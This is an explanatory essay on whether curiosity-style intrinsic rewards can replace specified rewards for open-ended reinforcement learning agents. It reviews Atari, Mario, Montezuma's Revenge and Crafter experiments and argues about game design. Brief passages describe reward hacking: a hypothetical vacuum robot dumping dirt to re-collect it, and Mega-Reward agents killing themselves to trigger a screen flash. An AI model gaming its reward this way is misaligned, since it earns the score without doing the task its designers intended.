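# Whether curiosity can replace specified reward in open-ended agents

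## Specified reward, curiosity and what "replace" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, called the reward. People usually decide beforehand what earns reward, such as points in a game, forward speed for a walking robot, or a correct answer to a sum. A smaller line of research, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized in the early 1990s, bases the reward on the program's own learning. In this approach, called artificial curiosity, the program earns reward when it meets something it could not predict or when its predictions improve, and nobody tells it which results are good.

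Whether curiosity can replace specified reward matters most for agents that must work for a long time in environments their designers never saw, where any list of good outcomes will be incomplete. "Replace" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

### Agents, policies and specified reward

Take a robot that vacuums an apartment. The robot is the agent. At each moment it is in some state (its position, its battery charge, the dirt its sensors pick up) and it chooses an action, such as driving on, vacuuming or returning to its dock. The rule that turns states into actions is its policy. Each action brings a reward, which is a single number, and training adjusts the policy so that the total over time grows. Most systems count later rewards for less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and so maximize

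r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the reward is +1 for cleaning a dirty patch and −10 for a dead battery, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The battery is nearly empty and a dirty patch is close by. Cleaning first earns 1 and then loses 0.9 × 10 = 9 when the battery dies, for a total of −8. Docking first earns nothing now and 0.9 for cleaning the patch afterwards. Training therefore pushes the policy toward docking first, although no one wrote a rule about docking.

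The designers could have tried to write such rules directly, as a table giving a value to every action in every situation. With five actions and ten yes-or-no facts about the apartment, the table would have 5,120 entries, and with forty facts it would have more than five trillion. It would also leave out facts the designers hadn't anticipated, such as a toddler being asleep on the rug.

A reward removes the need for a table of actions, because the designers score results and leave the choice of actions to learning. But they still have to decide how to score those results. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the environment supplies the states, the actions and the way one state leads to the next, whereas the task designer has to craft the reward. In a standard simulated walking task, the reward adds terms for staying upright and moving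 forward, and subtracts a penalty for effort. Each term is somebody's guess at what good walking involves. If the guess is bad, training will reinforce whatever earns points, a failure called reward hacking. For example, a vacuuming robot scored by the gram of dirt it collects could raise its score by emptying its bin onto the rug and vacuuming up the dirt again, unless somebody had thought to penalize that.

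Specified reward is a score that people define in advance to tell an agent which outcomes are good. Most of the literature calls it "extrinsic reward."

### What makes a reward intrinsic

The opposite term, "intrinsic", comes from psychology, where it describes activity that a person or animal does for its own sake. Barto's *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes a 1957 experiment in which Dember, Earl and Paradise put rats, one at a time, in a figure-eight runway with plainer stripes on one loop and more complex stripes on the other. Rats that preferred the plainer loop at first later spent most of their time in the complex one, while rats that preferred the complex loop at first rarely switched. The experimenters concluded that an animal prefers things moderately more complex than those it is used to, and that this preference shifts as the animal learns.

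The word "intrinsic" is a little misleading when applied to machines, because it suggests that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ in where they come from. Barto argues that every reward signal arises inside the organism. Even when an outside event such as a pat on the head triggers the signal, the brain produces it. The learning algorithm also works the same way whatever the source of the reward, which is why Schmidhuber could implement curiosity with a standard algorithm. Barto concludes that rewards lie on a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic.

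A more usable test looks at what the reward formula refers to. For Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a reward is intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime. Yu and colleagues add that intrinsic rewards usually have no tie to a specific task. Papers still use the term inconsistently. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to a reward that a language model earns for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. The reward's designers knew exactly what output they wanted, so it is a specified reward if the test is whether the formula describes a task.

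### Five intrinsic rewards

Five formulas cover most of what follows. In them, s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and f(s, a) is the agent's prediction of s′.

Prediction error is the gap between what the agent's model expected and what it observed: r = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖.

Information gain is the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its world works. If θ is the unknown rules of that world, then the reward for information gain is r = KL( p(θ | old data + new observation) ‖ p(θ | old data) ). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when the observation leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged.

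Learning progress is the drop in prediction error that an observation brings about: r = error before the update − error after it. (Belikov uses the name "learning progress" for the change in beliefs about θ as well, and treats the drop in error as a cheap approximation to it.)

A state-novelty reward is larger when the agent reaches a state it has rarely visited, however predictable that state is. A common form is r = 1/√N(s′), where N(s′) is the number of visits to state s′.

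Empowerment, E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), rewards being in states from which the agent's actions can lead to many distinguishable outcomes. The mutual information I measures how much knowing the next state S′ reduces uncertainty about the action A that produced it, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions over actions. When outcomes are deterministic, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different reachable outcomes. In Belikov's grid example, a cell with four open neighbors scores 2 bits. An agent walled in on all sides scores 0.

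The differences are easiest to see in a small example. A robot finds a wall switch in a dark room, and its model assigns a 50% probability that the switch works. The robot presses it, and the lamp's brightness goes from 0 to 1. Someone turns the lamp off again, and this repeats until the robot has pressed the switch a hundred times.

| Intrinsic reward | First press | Hundredth press |
|---|---|---|
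| Prediction error | 0.5 | 0 |
| Information gain | 1 bit | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0.5 | 0 |
| State novelty (lamp lit) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Empowerment (at the switch) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Prediction error, information gain and learning progress, which are curiosity rewards in the strict sense, all fall to zero once the robot has nothing left to learn about the switch. State novelty, which people often call a curiosity reward too, lasts longer because it depends on visit counts rather than knowledge. Empowerment stays at 1 bit, its value before the robot touched the switch, because it depends on the room and what the robot can do there.

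The three curiosity rewards differ if the switch lights the lamp at random half the time. Prediction error then stays at 0.5 forever, a trap researchers call the noisy TV, while information gain about the wiring falls to zero. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's history as a move away from that trap, from prediction error to learning progress and then to formulations such as information gain.

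Papers use "information gain" to measure two different things: changes in an agent's beliefs about the present state of the world, and changes in its beliefs about the world's rules. Belikov illustrates the difference with a fair die. On every throw, including the millionth, the agent learns which face came up, a gain of ln 6 nats, or about 2.6 bits. But by the millionth throw it learns nothing more about how dice behave, so only information gain about the rules fades when there is nothing left to learn.

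Two surveys divide intrinsic motivation methods along similar lines. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) sorts them into surprise, novelty and skill learning. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), which compares 24 intrinsic objectives, uses the categories curiosity, entropy and competency. The choice of objective affects behavior. In the experiments of *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), information gain led to more thorough exploration than state novelty did. An older dispute is about whether prediction or control comes first. Barto holds that prediction is useful only through control. For example, we cannot change the weather, but we can carry an umbrella if rain is forecast. By Barto's account, Schmidhuber would say that control is a by-product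 of behavior that serves better prediction.

### Open-ended agents

An open-ended agent is one that people expect to keep finding new things to do and learn, with no fixed list of tasks and no end point. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) traces the idea to artificial life, where researchers asked under what conditions an evolving system would keep producing novel forms. Amayuelas and colleagues distinguish open-ended curious agents, which decide for themselves what to investigate, from more limited ones, which investigate a domain that somebody gives them. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places today's systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, with language models that keep a memory in between.

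*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) gives a widely used formal definition of open-endedness. A system is open-ended, relative to an observer, if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Its products are novel if later ones keep surprising an observer who has stopped learning, and learnable if seeing more past products makes the next ones easier to predict.

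Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system could satisfy this forever without getting better at anything. They instead measure the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time. For example, if ten slot machines each pay a fixed amount, drawn at random between 0 and 1, a single pull reveals a real number exactly, which is formally an infinite amount of information. But naming the best machine takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, so the ten machines are not an open-ended environment by this measure. An endless catalogue of components would be one if most components did harm, a few helped, and the agent could combine any finite number of them, because there would always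 be another good component to find.

The objection seems right to me, but it doesn't carry over to an agent driven only by curiosity. Zhu and Van Roy can separate useful from useless information only because their environment provides a reward, which such an agent would not have.

### Three things "replace" can mean

Many systems use curiosity without replacing specified reward. Yu and colleagues give the usual method as a weighted sum, r = λr_int + (1 − λ)r_ext, where λ sets the share of the intrinsic reward. At λ = 0 the agent learns from specified reward alone, and between 0 and 1 curiosity supplements it. Replacement is a stronger idea, and it has three versions.

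Curiosity could replace specified reward as the way an agent gathers experience. In the agents built by Keller and colleagues, one part explores using an intrinsic reward, and its observations train a model of the environment. A separate part learns tasks from task rewards, without changing how the first part explores. One of their test beds is a simulated kitchen where a robot arm can move a kettle, work a light switch or slide a cabinet. People still have to specify what the arm should achieve, but no longer what it should try out beforehand.

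Curiosity could also be the whole training signal (λ = 1). A pure-curiosity agent never learns from a task score; the experimenters use one only afterwards, to see what the agent can do. Burda and colleagues tried this in 54 environments in 2018. If such an agent scores well, the score is a by-product of its learning, measured by a standard the experimenters chose.

In the boldest version of replacement, curiosity is a capable agent's final objective. The agent keeps pursuing it after deployment, and it is never replaced by a task reward.

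A household robot can show that curiosity can replace specified reward for gathering experience, but not for setting the final objective. Suppose the robot spends a month in a practice kitchen on a curiosity reward. It opens cupboards, runs taps and drops many cups, and by the end it can predict which doors stick and what a dishwasher does to a plate. Its owner then adds a specified reward for a clear table, and the robot plans with what it has learned and clears the table on the first evening.

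If the robot runs on the curiosity reward instead, it earns nothing for carrying a plate to the dishwasher once it has learned to predict what happens, just as it earns nothing for the hundredth press of the switch. It earns more for dropping a vase whose fall it cannot yet predict. The formula has no term for whether the vase is whole, so a discovery about breakage counts as much as an equally informative one about stacking plates. More practice would not fix this, because the problem is not a lack of knowledge.

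### Who writes a curiosity reward

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behavior from whether the criteria for success come from the agent or from outside. An ordinary reinforcement learner can evaluate its own behavior, because it learns from experience how well its actions turned out, but the reward function that defines success comes from outside. Intrinsic motivation, such as curiosity, in their view reduces the dependence on outside criteria without ending it.

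Curiosity rewards still depend on human design. Yu and colleagues' classification lists the source of the standard ones as "human", as it does for rewards derived from people's demonstrations or stated preferences. The exceptions are methods in which an AI model supplies the judgment, and those models learned from text and images that people made. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) makes the same point about self-directed learners more broadly: an engineered signal, such as prediction error, novelty or learning progress, still defines what counts as success.

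The designer of a curiosity reward still has to decide what the robot predicts. If it predicts raw camera images, it can earn reward by watching a curtain move in a draft. Belikov describes a common remedy, which is to train a network to infer the robot's action from the states before and after it, and to compute the reward from the features this network picks out. These features exclude the curtain because the robot's actions don't affect it, but they also exclude anything else the robot cannot influence, even if it would be worth knowing about. If the reward is for state novelty, the designer has to decide when two states count as the same. A robot that treats every position of every cushion as a new state can keep earning reward in one living room for years.

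A curiosity reward doesn't specify which outcomes are good. This makes it attractive because a formula that doesn't depend on specific objects can run unchanged in a kitchen, a mine or a video game. But designers also lose their usual way of telling the agent what they want, such as keeping a vase intact.

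## What pure-curiosity agents achieved in video games

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) was the first large-scale test of pure-curiosity agents. It covered 54 environments: 48 Atari console games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong in which the agent controls both paddles, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. The published runs used curiosity as the only reward in every environment except the mazes, where they added a reward for reaching a goal.

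### The algorithm

The agent's observation, x, is the last four frames of the game in grayscale, each shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. Training repeats four steps.

1. A neural network φ, the embedding network, turns x into a list of 512 numbers, called features.
2. The agent chooses an action a, and a second network f predicts the features of the next observation x′.
3. The game moves on, φ computes the actual features of x′, and the agent earns the squared error of its prediction, r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖².
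4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy toward actions that led to more reward. Meanwhile f trains on the same experience to make its errors smaller.

Suppose there are only two features, and the ball in Breakout is about to hit a brick. If f predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the result is (0.8, 0.1), the agent's reward is the squared error, 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. After many similar hits, f might predict (0.7, 0.2), and the reward for the same event falls to 0.02. To keep getting large rewards, the agent has to reach arrangements of bricks that f cannot yet predict well.

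The reward for any given behavior shrinks as f improves, which makes training unstable. Burda and colleagues countered this by rescaling the rewards during training and collecting experience from 128 copies of each game at once.

### Four choices of what to predict

Burda and colleagues wanted φ to produce features that were compact enough to predict, kept the important information, and stayed stable during training. Stability matters because a familiar scene can produce prediction errors again if φ changes. They compared four options, none of which clearly meets all three requirements.

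| Features | Where φ comes from | Stable | Compact | Keeps what matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No embedding; f predicts the raw screen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random | A network with random weights that never trains | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Inverse dynamics | A network that learns to infer the action from the screens before and after it | No | Yes | Maybe |
| Variational autoencoder | A network that learns to compress the screen and reconstruct it | No | Yes | Yes |

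Agents rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels did badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Autoencoder features did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features and were somewhat unstable, so only the latter two were tested on the full set of Atari games. Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in 55% of those games. The small gap suggests that Atari screens are visually simple, since the random features came from a network with random weights.

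Learned features had a clearer advantage in Mario. Agents trained on level 1-1 then moved to new levels, still driven only by curiosity. The earlier training helped on level 1-2 with either kind of features. On level 1-3, where the colors change from day to night, it helped only the agents using learned inverse dynamics features.

### Why the agents never heard that the game was over

Atari environments normally send the agent a signal when an episode ends, and the learning algorithm then counts no reward beyond that point. With a curiosity reward, this reveals much of the task to the agent.

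The squared error is never negative, so an agent can expect some reward while it is still playing and none after the game ends. Suppose the agent earns about 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. Its expected future reward is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and it loses all of that when it loses its last life. It would therefore learn to stay alive even if nothing on the screen was worth investigating. In many games, staying alive is most of what an agent needs to do to score. Burda and colleagues point out that in Breakout an agent could score highly with a reward of +1 for every step it survives.

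"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" removed the end-of-episode signal, so the sum of future rewards continued past "game over" into the next game. If playing on is worth 100 and restarting is worth 90, an agent that dies loses only 10 instead of 100. In practice the agents still avoided dying, because it sent them back to an opening they could already predict.

The score was still visible on the screen, which gave the agent another source of information about the task. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a blog post about this work, reports that the curious agent played Bowling better than agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score. It suggests that this happened because the scoreboard's flashing after a strike is hard to predict.

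### Scores, levels and rallies

With inverse-dynamics features, the curious agent outscored a random agent in 36 of 48 Atari games (75%). With random features, it did so in 70%. The appendix gives slightly lower figures, 71% and 67%, for most of the training period. An agent with no relevant skill should beat random play in about half the games by luck, so these results are well above chance. In a few games, however, the curious agent did worse than random.

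In Super Mario Bros., the agent passed several levels when trained on 128 copies of the game. With 2,048 copies, it discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The runs are compared by number of training updates, but each update in the larger run used 16 times as much play. The results therefore show that curiosity keeps producing progress as experience grows, but not that the agent learns quickly.

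Much of the improvement over earlier work came from training rather than the reward. A 2017 agent with nearly the same curiosity reward had covered 30% of Mario's first level. *RLeXplore* (2024), a software library for intrinsic rewards, later reproduced that result. It also trained an agent to finish the level with a different intrinsic reward, RIDE, which favors actions that change the agent's learned summary of the scene.

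When one agent controlled both Pong paddles, the score could not measure its performance because every point won was also a point lost, so the experimenters measured the length of play instead. Rallies grew longer until they broke the Atari emulator, which started cycling through background colors and stopped responding. Against the game's built-in opponent, the agent also kept the ball in play rather than trying to win, and its games lengthened while its score leveled off. This behavior is consistent with the reward formula, which does not favor winning points.

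Results on the robot tasks were harder to measure. One agent learned to hit two balls with a simulated paddle when they came within reach. Another, controlling a simulated ant with eight joints, learned something like walking, though distance along the track was a poor measure because curiosity doesn't reward following the track.

### How much better than random?

The 75% figure is the share of games in which the agent beat random play, by any margin. A score of 230 against random play's 228 counts the same as a score a hundred times as large.

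Two later papers report scores for agents of this type. Song, Wang and colleagues (2019) retrained them on 18 Atari games in *Mega-Reward*, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022) retrained them on a few others in *Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity*. The table takes its curiosity scores for Alien, Kangaroo and Ms. Pac-Man from Gao and colleagues and the other curiosity scores from Song and colleagues. The random and human scores come from a list in Gao and colleagues' paper. The last column shows what percentage of the gap between random and human play the curiosity agents closed. These percentages are rough because the set-ups differ.

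| Game | Random play | Curiosity alone | Human | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 145 | 30.5 | 499% |
| Up'n Down | 533 | 8,002 | 11,693 | 67% |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 557 | 3,035 | 17% |
| Kung-Fu Master | 259 | 3,042 | 22,736 | 12% |
| Alien | 228 | 374 | 7,128 | 2% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 413 | 6,952 | 2% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 422 | 42,055 | 1% |

The curious agent far outscored the human reference player in Breakout but scored only slightly above random in Alien, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. A "better than random" percentage would count all seven games equally.

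Adding the game score to the reward makes a large difference. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of agent scored 12,923 in Kangaroo with both rewards and 557 with curiosity alone, although the run with both rewards was twice as long. The 2018 result suggests that a curiosity reward often carries some information about a game's score, but it doesn't show that the reward makes an agent good at the game.

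### Mega-Reward and the comparison with human players

Song and colleagues tested whether a different intrinsic reward could close the gap. Their mega-reward is based on control rather than surprise, so it is closer to empowerment than to curiosity. The method divides the screen into a 4 × 4 grid. One model estimates which squares the agent's last action affected directly, and another estimates which squares influence which others from one frame to the next. Chaining the two gives an estimate of indirect control, and the reward is the increase in total control. In Pong, the agent at first controls only its paddle. When the paddle hits the ball, the agent gains control of the ball too and earns a reward.

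Among agents trained on seven different intrinsic rewards, with no game score, those trained on mega-reward came first in 13 of the 18 games. Those trained on prediction-error curiosity came first in Bowling and Kung-Fu Master.

Song and colleagues also compared their mega-reward agent with a PPO agent trained on the game score and with professional human players. The mega-reward agent did much better than the score-trained agent in eight games, about as well in two and worse in eight. It scored well above the professionals in seven games, close to them in two and below them in nine. The "human-level play" in the paper's subtitle describes an average over games in which the agent often scored far above or far below humans.

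The experimenters masked the score display so that the agent couldn't learn about the score by looking at it. The prediction-error agent still had the best Bowling score of the seven, which casts some doubt on the scoreboard explanation for that game. But the masking may have been incomplete, since in the paper's illustration from Pong, the displayed score is among the things the agent controls after its opponent misses.

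Because of a flaw in the reward, the agent learned to get itself killed in games that ended with the screen flashing for a few seconds. Its death triggered the flash, which the reward counted as control over the whole screen.

Song and colleagues also question this way of testing, because a high score depends on the game as well as the agent. If a game took away points where it now awards them, an agent trained without the score would behave exactly as before and would probably do worse than random play.

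### Montezuma's Revenge without the score

Montezuma's Revenge was the best-known example of a game where exploration is hard. The player has to dodge deadly obstacles and collect keys across the 24 rooms of the first level, and even a perfect player takes hundreds of steps between scoring points.

An agent rewarded for prediction error did badly in the game. The environment sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room could not predict whether its next step would take it into the next one. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms, a naturally occurring case of the noisy-TV problem.

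*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaced predicting what happens next with predicting features of the current observation. A target network g with fixed random weights turns the observation x into features. A predictor network ĝ learns to reproduce those features from the same observation, and the reward is its error, ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖². Because the right answer depends only on the current screen, chance events cannot keep the error high, and it falls as similar screens come up again. The reward behaves like a soft visit count, which makes it a state-novelty reward rather than a curiosity reward in the strict sense.

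Without using the game score, these agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. In the best configuration, four of five runs reached 6,700 in their best single game, though not in a typical one. The average human score was 4,753. Scores rose at first because picking up a key is novel and opens the way to new rooms. Once handling the objects had become familiar, the agents had no reason to do it again.

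The better-known results from this paper came from agents that also trained on the game score. They averaged 8,152 points, above the human average, and one longer run visited all 24 rooms and finished the level with 17,500. Even these agents rarely planned far ahead. To finish the level, an agent must save two keys for the last two doors by leaving easier doors closed, which the agents did only occasionally and by chance. Once they had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept putting themselves in danger, for instance by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. A possible explanation, according to the paper, is that dangerous situations are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience.

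The score-free agents explored more rooms in this game without the end-of-episode signal. A player trying a risky jump toward a secret room will probably die several times first, and an agent that treats death as the end of all reward learns to avoid the jump. The signal can therefore raise scores in a game that mainly requires survival but hinder the agent in one that requires risks.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

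Most of the agents described so far date from 2018 and 2019, and learning algorithms and test environments have changed since. Newer experiments without a score have had mixed results.

Santana, Costa and Colombini (2025), in *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, built the predictor from small modules that compete to represent different parts of the scene. Their agent beat a version of the 2018 curiosity agent in 16 of 18 Atari games, including Ms. Pac-Man, where it scored 1,358 points against 380. However, they treated death as the end of the game for both agents, which brought back the signal that the 2018 study had removed. They credit part of the high scores in action games to the agent learning that death ends the episode early. The comparison is still informative, but neither agent's scores measure the effect of curiosity alone. The baseline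 was also weak, scoring 110 points in Asterix, where Gao and colleagues list 210 for random play.

Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, is a harder test because it generates a new map for every episode and offers a long tree of things to collect and build. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, gave adults and children up to 20 minutes with the game and told them nothing about its aims. They trained artificial agents for a million steps, some on an intrinsic reward for visiting varied states, some on one modeled on information gain, and some on a specified reward that fitted the game's structure. Adults beat both kinds of intrinsically motivated agent on all five measures of exploration, which included the share of the map visited and the number of achievements unlocked. People bring a lifetime of knowledge to such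 a game, so that comparison is not only about motivation. The comparison between agents avoids this problem, and the agents with the specified reward beat the intrinsically motivated ones on most measures.

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) accepts that curiosity can make a score unnecessary in Atari, but argues that Game Boy titles such as Pokémon and Zelda "cannot be cleared with curiosity alone." It instead uses curiosity to search each game for material for a written guide. An agent earned reward for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen, and a model that handles both images and text studied the most novel stretches of play and wrote the guide. The same model then used the guides to attempt short tasks, such as unlocking a door. Its success rate rose from 72% to 88% in one Bomberman game but fell in several other games, and the average across all ten games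 went from 40.7% to 41.5%.

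## Why novelty and progress coincide in games, and where they part

Agents trained in 2018 on curiosity alone, without receiving the game's score, outscored random play in about three-quarters of their Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggested that game design may partly explain this. Designers arrange a game so that players who follow their interest move through it in the intended order, which means an agent that seeks novelty would also make progress.

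If that explanation is right, it limits what we can learn about open-ended agents from the game results, because nobody has arranged a mine or a forest in this way.

### The argument, with Breakout as the example

The explanation rests on three premises.

1. Designers put new scenery, enemies and rules behind progress, so a player has to do the things that earn points in order to see them.
2. Dying sends the player back to an opening that the player already knows well.
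3. A curiosity reward is high for what the agent cannot yet predict and low for what it can.

If all three hold, an agent that maximizes its curiosity reward will, as a by-product, tend to earn points and avoid ending the game.

Super Mario Bros. fits the first premise almost literally, because the unseen part of each level and the exit both lie to the right. Breakout is a less obvious fit because it has no new scenery to reach. The player uses a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points. Every point therefore changes the wall, and the number of possible arrangements grows quickly. A wall of 108 bricks has one arrangement when full, 108 with one brick gone, and 5,778 with two gone. The ball's path depends on where the gaps are, so an agent that keeps hitting bricks keeps meeting situations its model has not learned to predict.

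The second premise holds in Breakout because the game restores the familiar full wall of bricks when the agent runs out of lives. The agent therefore learns to keep the ball in play, which is also how a player scores.

In Pong the last step fails, because a player scores by ending rallies and the curious agent learned to prolong them.

### A corridor and a tree

A novelty-seeking agent's score depends heavily on where the points are. In a corridor of 20 rooms with one point in each, an agent that starts in the first room and earns a state-novelty reward always moves on to the next unvisited room, so it collects all 20 points in 19 moves. An agent that chose left or right at random would need 380 moves on average to reach the last room, counting the times it bumps into the end wall. The novelty-seeker would take the same route if the points weren't there.

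Suppose the environment is a tree in which the agent chooses among ten doors four times in a row, ending in one of 10,000 rooms. Only one room holds a point. All the rooms are equally new at first, so novelty doesn't help the agent choose between them. An agent that never repeats a room finds the point after about 5,000 tries on average, compared with 10,000 for random choices. It then has no reason to return, because that room is now familiar and thousands of others are still new.

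The gap grows with time. Over 20,000 tries, the novelty-seeker visits each leaf twice and scores 2 points, the average for random play. An agent that searched just as systematically but learned from the points would also need about 5,000 tries to find the right leaf, but it could then return to that leaf on each of the remaining 15,000.

A designer can make the tree much easier without telling the agent anything about the point. Suppose that at each step nine doors lead back to the start and the tenth opens onto a room with new scenery. An agent that remembers the right doors tries an average of 4.5 wrong ones at each of the four steps, so it reaches the point on about its 19th try instead of its 5,000th.

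The game-design explanation describes this kind of help, which gets an agent to find the point but not to go back for it. The score-free agents in Burda and colleagues' second 2018 paper had the same problem with the keys in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Atlantis, Ice Hockey and a television in a maze

Burda and colleagues name Atlantis and Ice Hockey among the games in which curiosity-driven agents did worse than random agents. They suggest that in such games the score may have little to do with exploration, or the agent may explore badly, but they don't say which explanation applies to which game.

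The rules of the two games make the first reason plausible. In Atlantis, the player fires from fixed guns at ships passing overhead, so there is nowhere new to go, and even random firing hits something. In Ice Hockey, the score is the player's goals minus the opponent's. Letting in a goal may be as hard to predict as scoring one, and a curiosity reward does not depend on which side scored.

Randomness can also separate novelty from progress. Burda and colleagues saw no sign of this in their game experiments, so they tested for it deliberately in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned a specified reward of 1. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, so they had no reward to learn from. Agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned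 to reach it every time.

The experimenters then added a literal noisy TV to the maze, along with an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, but in long enough runs, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

These agents earned a reward for reaching the goal, so the experiment measured how much noise distracts an agent from a task it already has. A pure-curiosity agent would have had no reason to leave the television except to seek other things it could not predict.

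Games may suit curiosity unusually well because their outcomes are mostly predictable. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, a study of three Atari games and Minecraft, found that more than 80% of the combinations of screen and action in its records had only one observed outcome. Some of those combinations will have occurred only once, which inflates the figure. Still, an agent in a mostly predictable world can seek out prediction errors without getting stuck on noise, and this advantage doesn't depend on where designers put the scenery.

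### Comparing novelty with scores and with human play

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, studied more directly how novelty relates to score. They recorded seven agents playing Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge for 100 million frames each. One agent did nothing, one acted at random and one trained on the game score. The other four used prediction-error curiosity or random network distillation, each with and without the game score. Five of the seven also played a Minecraft task that rewards chopping wood.

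The researchers then computed several quantities from each agent's whole record, after shrinking every screen to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness to make the computation feasible. Input entropy measures novelty by how varied the agent's screens were. Information gain and empowerment have roughly the meanings given earlier. The table shows how strongly each quantity correlated with the task score across agents, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation.

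| Environment | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Minecraft | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.59 |

With at most seven agents in each row, none of these correlations is statistically significant, as Matusch and colleagues point out. The Minecraft figures are especially fragile because the agent that did nothing saw little and earned nothing, while the other four earned almost the same as one another. Without the idle agent, the correlation of 0.98 drops to about −0.2, based on the rounded values in the paper's appendix. The Breakout correlation of 0.85 barely changes when the idle agent is left out.

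The individual agents' results are more informative. In Breakout, both agents that trained without the score earned more points per step than the agent that trained on the score alone. In Seaquest, a submarine game in which sharks and divers appear at random, seeing more varied screens did not lead to a higher score. The random network distillation agent without the score saw the most varied screens of all seven agents but earned slightly less than random play. The agent that trained only on the score saw hardly more variety than random play but earned about five times as much.

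Matusch and colleagues also compared the agents with people. They took all the screens reached by either a human player or an agent and measured the share reached by both. Across all four environments, this overlap correlated more strongly with input entropy (0.89) and information gain (0.79) than with the task score (0.67). We would expect this if designers use novelty to guide people, since people would then play somewhat like novelty-seekers.

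There is reason for caution because the human records were small and nobody knows what instructions the players had received. Part of the relation may also be mechanical, since an agent stuck on a few screens cannot overlap much with anyone. The results for information gain also depend on how it is estimated. The published version counts each kind of transition once and has a correlation of 0.49 with the score. When the researchers counted every repetition, the correlation was −0.44.

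Lidayan and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown instructions in their Crafter experiment by telling players nothing about the game's aims. Players who unlocked more achievements tended to have higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. The researchers suggest that a player can gain plenty of information by trying every action in every situation, even though most of them do nothing. In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then leveled off, while empowerment kept rising. So even in a game where discoveries build on one another, only some kinds of novelty correlate with progress, and variety may matter less once a player has seen most of the game.

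### Does curiosity succeed only because of the designers?

Burda and colleagues wrote that game design "may" explain their results. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that curiosity scores well *only* because designers put progress where the novelty is.

The trail that designers lay can clearly help, as the tree shows. This explanation also fits the Mario results and the failures in games with little to discover. But all of this evidence is correlational, because none of these studies changed where novelty appears in a game and measured the effect on the score. The explanation could also be circular. If a game counts as well designed for curiosity whenever a curious agent does well in it, and as an exception whenever the agent does badly, no result could contradict the explanation. Avoiding this requires a measure of how novelty is distributed in a game that does not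 depend on the agent's score.

Some of the evidence points to causes other than a designed trail. The restart rule alone gives a curious agent a reason to survive, and would do so in any environment where failure leads back to the same familiar place. The simulated robots learned to move in simulators that had no levels to unlock and whose designers had not hidden new scenery behind skilled movement. A robot that moves well changes more of what it sees than one that lies still.

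An experiment could separate these causes by using four versions of one game, all with the same controls, enemies, points and total amount of scenery. Two versions would place the new scenery along the path to the points, and the other two would place it in dead ends. Within each pair, death would return the player to the usual start in one version and to a random place in the other. If the placement of scenery alone explains the curious agent's advantage, the agent should do no better than random play when the scenery is in dead ends, even if death returns it to the start. If it still does better, the restart rule or something else is contributing.

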